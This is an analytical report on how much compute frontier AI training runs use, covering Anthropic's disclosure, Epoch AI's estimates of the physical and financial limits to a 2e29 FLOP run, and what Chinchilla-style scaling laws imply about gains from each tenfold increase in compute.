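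Anthropic published no figure for any individual model, so outsiders have to take its general statement on trust. The company also has a stake in the matter. Two state AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use 1e26 FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering such thresholds to 1e25. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, another Chinese news report, McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, but admits that Anthropic cannot see their data. McCandlish also expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. The statement makes the company's engineers look good, but it is somewhat easier to believe because it also supports a rule that would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation.

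The disclosure also suggests that some earlier expectations were too high. In early 2025 Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 1e26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note on Willison's blog (2025). If Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4e25 FLOP for that model is right, most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than three times as much training compute. Epoch AI had projected from past trends that around 30 notable models would exceed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027. That projection now looks high, since most of Anthropic's releases are below that threshold. backslashN worried about proposed international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since dangerous models might come from clusters too small to attract attention. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require.

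### Three positions on one scale

The table sets the estimates against the endpoint of 2e29 FLOP.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Source of the figure | Orders remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1e25 | Epoch AI, from hardware and training time | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4e25 | Epoch AI, from benchmark scores | 3.5 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | below 1e26 | Anthropic | more than 3.3 |
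| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5e26 | Epoch AI, speculative | 3.1 |
| Fable 5 (2026) | 3e26 | Nesov, after the disclosure | 2.8 |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6e26 | Epoch AI, from hardware and xAI's statements | 2.6 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5e26 | Epoch AI, scaled up from Grok 3 | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 9e26 | Hardware calculation above | 2.3 |
| Mythos 5 (2026) | 1.3e27 | Nesov, before the disclosure | 2.2 |

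A model at 1e26 has covered 17% of the distance from GPT-4 to 2e29, and one at 1.3e27 has covered 45%. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, the 13-fold increase between them would take 19 months. AI's position on this scale could be defined by the largest run, the most capable model, or a typical release by a leading company.

The size of a company's largest training run depends on how much of its hardware it will commit to a single model. xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, probably had the least compute of the five leading developers at the end of 2025, at about 615,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, yet its Grok 4 was the largest run that Epoch AI lists as known. Transformer reports that observers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than the smaller models GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought that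 xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result because algorithms are hard to improve and money is easy to spend.

The most capable model may have been trained with less compute than the largest, since ability also depends on training methods and reinforcement learning. On Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4, Opus 5.5 scores 177.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, according to 机器之心. The comparison favors Anthropic because it tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. But Infobae reports that the earlier Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra on several coding and mathematics tests. If Fable 5 used 3e26 FLOP and GPT-6 Astra used 9e26, Anthropic matched or passed its rival with perhaps a third of the compute. Nesov suspects Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with further training, which would narrow the compute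 gap by an unknown amount.

Unreleased models make it even harder to locate the top model on the compute scale. An internal Anthropic model from November 2026 scores 186.3 on the same index, nearly seven points above Fable 5.2. Nesov thinks it may come from a new pretraining run that used better methods without a large increase in size. If so, the most capable model with a known score could be at about the same point on that scale as Fable.

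A typical release is probably lower on the compute scale. Companies sell models at a range of prices, and larger models cost more per use, so most releases are smaller than the largest model the company could train. Many releases also build on an existing base model, so a year with many releases can bring very little increase in training compute.

The largest estimates have risen less than the long-term trend would suggest. From GPT-4 to Grok 3, the largest estimate rose 22-fold in 23 months, or about fivefold a year. At that pace, it would have reached about 9e27 FLOP by December 2026. The estimates for GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5 are seven to ten times lower, even with Nesov's original figure for Mythos. Either the largest runs have grown much more slowly since early 2025, or a developer has done a far larger run without publishing enough for outsiders to estimate it.

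## How large could training runs become, and by when?

Researchers estimate how large training runs could become either by extending past growth into the future or by adding up the power, chips, data and money that a developer could gather for a single run. In 2024, both methods gave Epoch AI an estimate of about 2e29 FLOP by 2030. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a run of that size, and perhaps a larger one, will be physically possible around then. It is much harder to predict when anyone will carry it out. Starting from Grok 4, the largest runs would reach that size in 2029 if they grew fivefold a year, and in about 2043 if they grew only as fast as chips become cheaper.

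### Extending the trend

The largest training runs of 2024 used about 5e25 FLOP, and Epoch AI put past growth at fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would bring the largest runs to 5e25 × 4⁶, or about 2e29 FLOP, by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, points out that anyone who extended the trend in 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest 2024 run with reasonable accuracy.

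Small differences in the annual growth rate compound into large ones over six years. The more recent estimate of fivefold growth has a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI. From the same starting point, fivefold growth leads to 7.8e29 FLOP and sixfold growth to 2.3e30. Even if the trend holds, the endpoint varies by more than a factor of ten between fourfold and sixfold growth.

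Whether the growth in training compute will continue depends on what has been driving it. Epoch AI attributes the growth since 2018 to annual increases of 1.69-fold in the number of chips in a frontier run, 1.53-fold in training time and 1.41-fold in the speed of each chip. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest. Developers can buy more chips as long as they have money and electricity, and chip designers still expect improvements. The growth in training time is harder to sustain, because at 1.53-fold a year, runs would soon take several years to finish.

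### Adding up the limits

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis examined whether electric power, chip production, training data or delays inside the computing system might stop the trend before 2030. It assumed that a training run would last two to nine months and that one developer could obtain 10% to 40% of the available power or chips. The last column of the table compares each result with Grok 4.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude above Grok 4 |
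|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site (1–5 GW) | 1e28 to 3e29 | 1.3 to 2.8 |
| Power across many US sites (2–45 GW) | 2e28 to 2e30 | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| Chip production | 1e29 to 5e30 | 2.3 to 4.0 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 | 2.1 to 5.6 |
| Delays in the system | 3e30 to 1e32 | 3.8 to 5.3 |

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s using about 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would divide the power required by 24, so the run would need roughly 200 times as much power as Meta's, or 6 gigawatts (GW). A single site was unlikely to have that much, but developers can split a run between sites. Epoch AI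 projected that US data center capacity would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW, of which other uses would take 60 GW. If the largest company controlled a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one run, it would have 8 GW for that run.

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of very fast memory. In 2024, production was limited mainly by shortages of this memory and of the capacity to join it to processors. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, had ample capacity to make the processors themselves, and that year's H100s used only about 5% of it. Epoch AI expected chip output to grow by 30% to 100% a year. In its central estimate, one developer could obtain the equivalent of 100 million H100s, enough for a training run of 9e29 FLOP.

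For data, Epoch AI assumed that developers would follow a common rule and use 20 training tokens per parameter. Putting that into the usual formula for training compute gives:

**Largest run the data allow = 6 × tokens² ÷ 20**

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text. Epoch AI's estimate of the available data ranges from roughly 450 trillion tokens, after discounting low-quality text, to 23 quadrillion, after adding images, video and repeated use of the same data. Because the formula squares the number of tokens, this fiftyfold uncertainty about data becomes an uncertainty of about 3,000-fold in compute. The formula's ratio of tokens to parameters is also uncertain. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 39 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the same data would support runs only half as large. The estimate also leaves out synthetic data, which might remove the data limit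 altogether, though using it would roughly double the compute required.

Delays limit the size of training runs because some of the work has to happen in order. Chips can process one batch of text in parallel, but they must update the model's parameters before they begin the next batch. Within each batch, the calculation also passes through the model's layers one after another, and communication between chips adds a delay at each layer. For the largest runs it considered, Epoch AI estimated that this delay would be at least about 300 to 400 millionths of a second. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so beyond a certain size, a run could not finish within nine months no matter how many chips the developer had. Epoch AI estimated that this size is larger than the power supply would allow by 2030.

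A training run needs power, chips, data and time, so the scarcest of them limits its size. Epoch AI expected that to be power, followed by chips, and concluded that a run of about 2e29 FLOP was likely to be feasible. This figure is the middle of the range that power spread across many sites would allow, and uncertainty about power alone means the limit could be ten times lower or higher. 2e29 is a convenient endpoint because it matches the extended trend, but that match does little to narrow the range.

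### What has changed since 2024

*AI in 2030* lowered the estimate slightly. With growth of four- to fivefold a year, Epoch AI expected the largest models of 2030 to take about 1e29 FLOP, which is 2.3 orders of magnitude above Grok 4 instead of 2.6. Epoch AI described this as 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025, but its own estimate for Grok 4 implies a factor of only 200. The run would need about 10 GW of power and a cluster worth some $200 billion. None of the physical limits looked certain to stop the trend before 2030, but Epoch AI expected developers to run short of public text, plausibly before 2027, and to rely increasingly on images, video and synthetic data.

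The supply of power has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed in 2024. It estimated then that US AI data centers would have 30 GW in 2030, but in *What you need to know about AI data centers*, it now expects them to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. A joint study by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, which Huq (2025) covered for S&P Global, suggested that US demand for AI power could exceed 50 GW by 2030. If one run could still get 26% of the total, as in the 2024 analysis, it would have 13 GW of that 50 GW instead of 8 GW. The joint study forecast that the largest single runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW.

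EPRI's newer projections for all US data centers are broadly consistent with Epoch AI's older projection of 90 GW of capacity. EPRI expects US data centers to use 380 to 790 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. Running at about half load, 90 GW of capacity would use nearly 400 terawatt-hours a year, close to the bottom of that range. EPRI's projections are about 60% higher than those it made in 2024, mainly because companies have announced so many new projects. It is still uncertain how many of those projects will open.

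The record for power capacity in a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Epoch AI expected five sites to reach 1 GW during the year, but in November Epoch AI still described the largest as approaching that size. If the record started from 1 GW at the end of 2026 and kept doubling at the same rate, it would pass 6 GW in early 2029.

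A training run of 2e29 FLOP would require far more computing power than any existing site has. The largest site that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, it would take more than ten years to complete the run. Finishing in nine months would require about 21 million H100-equivalents, or 14 sites of that size. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

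Judged by the worldwide supply of chips alone, though, a training run of 2e29 FLOP by 2030 now looks like a cautious estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, almost enough for a run of that size. If the world's stock grew 2.3-fold a year, it would reach 560 million by the end of 2029, and the run would need less than 4% of it. If the stock grew only 1.4-fold a year, the run would need 27%, close to the share that Epoch AI thought one developer could obtain.

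### Why longer runs stop paying

Growth in training compute may slow even if much larger runs are feasible, and the part of that growth that came from longer training is the most likely to end soon. For a given release date, starting earlier leaves more time to train but commits the developer to older methods and chips. If methods and chips improve steadily, there is a best length for the run, and a rival who starts later will overtake anyone who trains for longer than that.

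The calculation needs only two growth rates. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year. The best length is one divided by the sum of the natural logarithms of these factors:

**Longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years**

Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile training run is 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months after allowing for uncertainty in the growth rates. Faster progress shortens this limit because waiting to start a run then brings a larger gain. Training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

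Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives a later date because it allows runs of up to a year. It compares actual training compute, which has grown 4.8-fold a year, with the compute that the same hardware could have supplied in a full year, which has grown 3.2-fold a year. The two trends meet in March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030. After that, training compute could grow only as fast as the hardware behind it, unless developers accepted runs of more than a year. With a three-year limit, the trends would meet in 2031.

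Both dates may be too late. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* mentions reports that frontier training runs have settled at around two months. If that is correct, longer runs have already stopped contributing to growth in training compute, and developers would have to expand their clusters faster to keep it growing fivefold.

### Why training cannot outgrow the supply of chips

Training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips. This can continue only while each run uses a small part of that stock. *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run used about 2.5% of installed computing power, and that the installed total was growing 2.3-fold a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year and runs stayed the same length, a frontier run's share would pass a quarter after about three years.

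The leading companies' total compute has less room to grow than the compute used in a single training run. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year while the world's total tripled. If two companies with a combined 20% share kept growing at OpenAI's rate, and the world's total kept tripling, their share would reach about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five.

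From then on, training runs could grow only if the whole industry's computing capacity grew too. Chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year, so for new computing capacity to grow fourfold a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from the $1 trillion that Epoch AI thinks plausible for 2027, annual spending would reach $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically. Even without that speedup, it doesn't expect progress to stop, because companies that spend the same amount every year still add better chips to the ones they have.

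### Why larger clusters take longer to build

Larger projects also take longer to turn money into computing power. Epoch AI estimates that a company can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost at once, but needs about half a year to buy up to $1 billion worth. A $3 billion data center takes one to two years. A very large one, perhaps with its own power plant, costs $10 billion to $30 billion and takes two to three years. At around $300 billion, chip makers would have to build new factories, which takes four to five years. On average, each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year.

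Epoch AI argues that these delays slow investment because nobody knows how much revenue the next tenfold increase will bring in. Investors would rather fund one step and see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next, so the longer each step takes, the longer they wait to decide. At the time of Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing hardware and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. That pace would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the added delays push that to about 2035.

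So far investors have been less patient than this model assumes. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Companies can also build faster under pressure. xAI finished its first Colossus cluster in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years, though gigawatt sites still take about two years. The model applies to a company's whole stock of hardware, so a developer could keep enlarging its training runs for another year or two by giving them a larger share of the hardware it already has.

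### Why spending meets a ceiling

Nesov, whose estimates for Anthropic's models appear above, has made the starkest argument for a slowdown. The computing power of the largest training system rose about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year, from GPT-4's cluster in 2022 to the one OpenAI planned for its Texas site in 2026. Cheaper computing accounts for only a factor of about 1.4 a year, and larger budgets account for the rest. A leading system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. If costs kept growing at that rate, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2028 figure was just about possible, but doubted that anyone would pay the 2030 one unless AI had become far more capable by then.

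Once budgets stop rising, training systems can grow only as fast as compute gets cheaper, which is about 1.4-fold per year. Nesov calculated that training systems would become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years. The calculation assumes that AI won't earn enough to justify larger budgets.

The growth rate of 1.4-fold a year is also uncertain. Chip makers could cut their large profit margins, which Nesov thinks would shorten the wait by almost three years, but only once. If the largest budgets still rose slowly, growth would be closer to 1.55-fold a year and the second 2,000-fold increase would come around 2045. But chip makers might spend less on research if their sales stopped growing, which would make prices fall more slowly.

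Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that capital spending by nine large cloud companies would rise 106% in 2026, to $957 billion, and a further 60% in 2027. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, 60% more money would buy about 2.4 times as much new computing power as in 2026. A $140 billion training system would take less than a tenth of the 2027 total, so Nesov's figure for 2028 no longer looks extreme.

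Company finances also show signs of strain. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports one analyst's estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will invest about $600 billion more through 2028 than their businesses generate in cash. They would have to borrow the difference or raise it from investors. Alphabet's shares fell 7% the day after it raised its spending plan for the year to as much as $205 billion, according to Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026).

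However, predictions of a ceiling have a poor record so far. Mint also reports that analysts have raised their estimates of 2027 spending by an average of 183% across five companies, compared with a usual revision of 33%. Revenue is growing too. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Spending can't keep doubling in an economy that grows a few percent a year, so a ceiling must exist, but the 2026 figures don't show where it is.

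### From orders of magnitude to years

The time needed to cover a distance on the compute scale is the number of orders of magnitude divided by the orders gained each year:

**Years = orders remaining ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)**

The table applies this to the 2.6 orders of magnitude between Grok 4 (July 2025) and 2e29 FLOP.

| Yearly growth | What it assumes | Years per order of magnitude | Years for 2.6 orders | Date reached |
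|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | The trend since 2020 continues | 1.4 | 3.7 | Spring 2029 |
| 2.5-fold | Runs grow as fast as the computing power of new chips | 2.5 | 6.5 | Early 2032 |
| 1.4-fold | Budgets stay flat and chips get cheaper | 6.8 | 18 | 2043 |

The date in the fivefold row is already hard to meet. If GPT-6 Astra took 9e26 FLOP, 2.3 orders of magnitude remained in September 2026, so even with fivefold growth from then on, the date would slip to early 2030.

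The slowest row describes a slowdown that began in 2025, earlier than Nesov expected. On Nesov's timetable, a $140 billion system in 2028 could train a model with about 5e28 FLOP. Reaching 2e29 FLOP would then take until around 2032, because the remaining 0.6 orders of magnitude would take four years at 1.4-fold annual growth. In a more detailed projection from 2026, Nesov put the largest pretraining runs at 1e29 FLOP in 2030 and 2.2e29 in 2031. Those figures assume 8-bit arithmetic and would be several times lower at 16 bits, which Nesov now thinks Anthropic uses.

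Errors in the compute estimates also shift the projected date more when growth is slow. A threefold error in the figure for today's largest run moves the date by eight months at fivefold annual growth, but by more than three years at 1.4-fold growth. At the slower rate, the tenfold uncertainty about power on either side of 2e29 corresponds to nearly seven years.

### Why a feasible run may never happen

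Epoch AI's 2024 analysis based its endpoint on the assumption that a company would put about 80% of its chips into its largest run, but developers have other uses for those chips. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI reports that 60% to 80% of large developers' compute has gone to inference, which leaves 20% to 40% for all kinds of training. If the largest run got 30% of a company's chips instead of 80%, an endpoint of 2e29 FLOP would fall to 7.5e28, or by 0.4 orders of magnitude.

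OpenAI, like Anthropic, trains models with far less compute than its hardware could supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. In 100 days at 40% utilization, that hardware could supply 5.9e27 FLOP, more than six times the central estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute.

A larger run also has to be worth more to the developer than other uses of the same chips, such as running existing models for paying users, testing better methods, or training several smaller models. A very large model costs more each time someone uses it, and if good data are scarce, the extra compute may improve it less than earlier increases did. Kaplan's remark that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 1e26 FLOP in one run suggests that at least one leading company sees cheaper ways to make progress. Governments could also forbid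 or delay the largest runs, and Epoch AI lists tight regulation among the most credible reasons for the trend to break.

Developers might also go beyond 2e29 FLOP. Epoch AI deliberately left out an all-out effort to build power plants and chip factories. It estimated that if TSMC devoted all its advanced production to AI chips until 2030, those chips could support a run of 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP, which is 3.3 to 4.6 orders of magnitude above Grok 4. Power would then be the main obstacle, because new transmission lines in the United States typically take about ten years to build. Companies would have a reason to try if AI could replace a large share of human work, since the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year.

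## How much improvement does each tenfold increase in compute bring?

Each tenfold increase in training compute removes about a third of the avoidable error in a language model's predictions of text. The 400-fold increase from Grok 4 to a run of 2e29 FLOP would remove 60% to 66% of that error. These figures are extrapolated from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs far smaller than today's. They also describe only prediction error, which is an unreliable guide to what a model can do.

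### The Chinchilla formula

Developers measure prediction error as pretraining loss. The model assigns a probability to each token in a test text based on the tokens before it, and the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities. At a loss of 1.8, a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens, because e^1.8 is about 6.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula to their losses. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, a larger model that the team trained to test its conclusions:

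**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five quantities are fitted constants. E is the loss floor, which even a perfect predictor could not get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from using a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β determine how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. With an α of 0.34, for example, doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by 21%. Together, the two terms are the reducible loss, which more compute can remove.

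Training compute, C, is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. At the best split, moving a little compute from one to the other makes no difference to the loss. This happens when α times the second term equals β times the third. The best number of parameters then grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting these into the formula makes both terms shrink at the same rate:

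**Reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))**

A bad split between parameters and training text wastes compute. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

### Two fits to the same experiments

Researchers have published two sets of constants for the Chinchilla experiments. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of about 240 runs from the positions and colors of points in one of the original charts. They found that the 2022 constants fitted those results poorly because the 2022 paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which adds about 13% to the third term for a typical dataset, and because the original team's fitting program had stopped too early. The original team later confirmed that the program had stopped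 too early.

The 2024 constants are the better guide. They imply that the best ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas the 2022 constants imply about 70. The original team's other two methods also gave about 20, and the team trained Chinchilla at about that ratio.

With the 2024 exponents, αβ/(α+β) is 0.3478 × 0.3658 ÷ 0.7136, or 0.178. Raising 400 to the power of −0.178 gives 0.34, so 34% of the reducible loss would remain after a 400-fold increase in compute. The table shows the same calculation for both fits, using the unrounded constants and the best split at each size.

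| | 2022 fit | 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|
| α (parameters) | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β (tokens) | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| αβ/(α+β) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Reducible loss removed by 10 times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Reducible loss removed by 400 times the compute | 60% | 66% |
| Loss floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Total loss at 5e26 FLOP | 1.772 | 1.864 |
| Total loss at 2e29 FLOP | 1.725 | 1.833 |

The two fits give similar rates of improvement but very different floors. The floors differ by 0.124, about four times the standard error of the newer estimate. That gap is also at least two and a half times the reduction in loss from using 400 times more compute, which is 0.048 under the 2022 fit and 0.031 under the 2024 fit. Under the 2022 fit, a model trained with about 2.7e25 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 used, would have reached the 2024 floor. We therefore know what share of the reducible loss a larger run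 would remove much better than we know how much reducible loss there is.

Total loss would fall by only 1.7% to 2.7%. Under the 2024 fit, the model's uncertainty would drop from the equivalent of choosing among 6.45 equally likely tokens to choosing among 6.25. These figures assume the methods and text of 2022, so they are not estimates of Grok 4's loss. OpenAI and Anthropic published measured losses for their own models in November and December 2026.

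Other work suggests that the rate of improvement doesn't depend much on which web text is used or on small errors in parameter counts. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of web text and found that both exponents were about 0.353. With those exponents, 400 times the compute removes 65% of the reducible loss. The floor was 1.87, but floors for different texts aren't comparable because some texts are harder to predict. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the parameter counts reported for many of the smaller Chinchilla models were 5% to 7% higher than the standard formula for counting parameters gives. An error of 7% in N changes the second term by only about 2%.

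### Predicting far beyond the data

The largest runs in one of the Chinchilla study's main sets of experiments used 3e21 FLOP. Grok 4 used more than 100,000 times as much, and the endpoint of 2e29 FLOP is nearly eight orders of magnitude above those runs.

The formula predicts less well the further it is extended beyond the compute of the runs it was fitted to. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) first fitted it to all of one main part of the Chinchilla data, and it matched the results closely. They then fitted it to only the smaller runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times as much compute. These predictions were noticeably worse, and they worsened as the gap in compute grew. Li and Maddison's own formula, which also accounts for random noise in training, predicted losses better at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs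 it was fitted to, but the largest of those test runs used only 6e19 FLOP.

Even a formula with the right form can predict poorly, because very different constants may fit the same data equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of training runs, including one from the development of Llama 3. For each set, they fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way, searched for other constants that fitted at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest run's compute. Under the most pessimistic prediction, reaching the same loss would take 14 to 146 times as much compute as under the most optimistic, depending on the set.

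That disagreement is 1.1 to 2.2 orders of magnitude, when only 2.6 remain between Grok 4 and the endpoint. Part of it arises because the standard fitting method often misses the best available fit. The rest comes from the data. In an artificial example, two fits each within 1% of the best possible one still disagreed by a factor of 75.

These are extreme cases, and a typical forecast may do much better. "Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit" is the Delphi developers' own study of their family of openly available models, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*. Delphi's largest model used 1e23 FLOP, so even a successful forecast there would not test the range above Grok 4. A leading developer can check its predictions against its own large runs, but outsiders have to rely mostly on small ones.

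### When text runs short

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every training token is new. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5e26 FLOP needs about 41 trillion tokens, and one of 2e29 FLOP needs about 820 trillion, well above the roughly 500 trillion on the indexed web. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, said at a 2024 conference, "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more" (TechTalks, *Was GPT-4.5 a failure?*, 2025).

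The 2024 fit gives a rough idea of how much a data shortage would matter. Suppose a developer has only the 36 trillion tokens that this fit recommends for a run of 5e26 FLOP, and puts the whole 400-fold increase in compute into a larger model. The second term shrinks but the third stays the same, so the reducible loss falls by 45% instead of 66%. Even an infinitely large model could cut it by only 51%. With 100 trillion tokens, the 400-fold increase would cut it by 57%.

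The true losses would probably be higher than this calculation suggests. The model trained on 36 trillion tokens would have about 900 trillion parameters, or 0.04 tokens per parameter, and the formula is inaccurate when that ratio is so low. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs from their main fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because some had losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute. A 900-trillion-parameter model would also cost far too much to use.

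The formula has no term for repeated text, synthetic text, images or video, so developers cannot use it to estimate how much a synthetic or repeated token is worth compared with a new one written by a person.

### From loss to ability

A lower loss is useful only if it makes the model better at something people want. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined results on 46 tasks and found only 18 (39%) on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, went up and then down, got worse, or showed no clear pattern. The trends also depended on the experimental setup. On one test of common sense, scores rose steadily in one study and erratically in another that used some of the same training text.

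The 39% figure partly reflects how Lourie and colleagues defined predictability. They counted a task as predictable only if its scores followed a straight line after a standard transformation, so a sudden jump counted as a failure even if the model kept improving. Benchmark scoring is also part of the problem. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that other researchers blame the common practice of scoring only a model's top answer. The probability a model gives to the right answer can rise for a long time before that answer overtakes the alternatives and the score changes.

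Loss is a better guide to ability when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained on the same data to the same loss had similar abilities, even when their size, design and training settings differed. Keeping the data the same is hard on the way to 2e29 FLOP, because a shortage of text will push developers to change the data.

Some researchers skip the loss and predict scores directly from compute. Their forecasts have worked over different distances:

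| Study | What the researchers predicted | How far beyond the fitted runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times the compute | Average error of 2 percentage points |
| *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* | Success rates on one benchmark | About 100 times | Useful up to this distance, unreliable beyond it |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | School mathematics problems | 1,000 times | Error of less than 3 percentage points |

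*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of compute when the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. This formula predicted scores better than the usual method of predicting loss and then converting it to a score, because the errors from those two steps add up. The paper fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 percentage points above chance, because scores near chance were too noisy. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how far such forecasts reach by leaving progressively more of the larger runs out of the fit.

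van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to learn from models that are too weak to solve any problems. They gave the models varying amounts of help, such as part of a worked solution, and measured how scores rose with both help and compute. They could then estimate how a much larger model would do with no help at all. For the forecast in the table, the help came from a stronger model that could see the solution and influenced each word of the answer. Using only runs of up to 1e20 FLOP, the method came within 3 points of the 25.9% that a 1e23 FLOP model scored. A standard formula missed by 13 points, and still missed by 12 when the researchers added runs of up to 1e22 FLOP.

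A 1,000-fold forecast spans a larger increase in compute than the 400-fold increase from Grok 4 to the endpoint. But Grok 4 used 5,000 times as much compute as the largest model in that test. The models in the family also shared the same training method, whereas frontier developers change their methods with almost every model.

Scores on a single benchmark also have a ceiling, so the value of a tenfold increase depends on where a model starts. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of openly available models on six benchmarks. They estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute, rather than the average score. This score follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, so a tenfold increase raises it most in the middle of the curve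 and little near either end.

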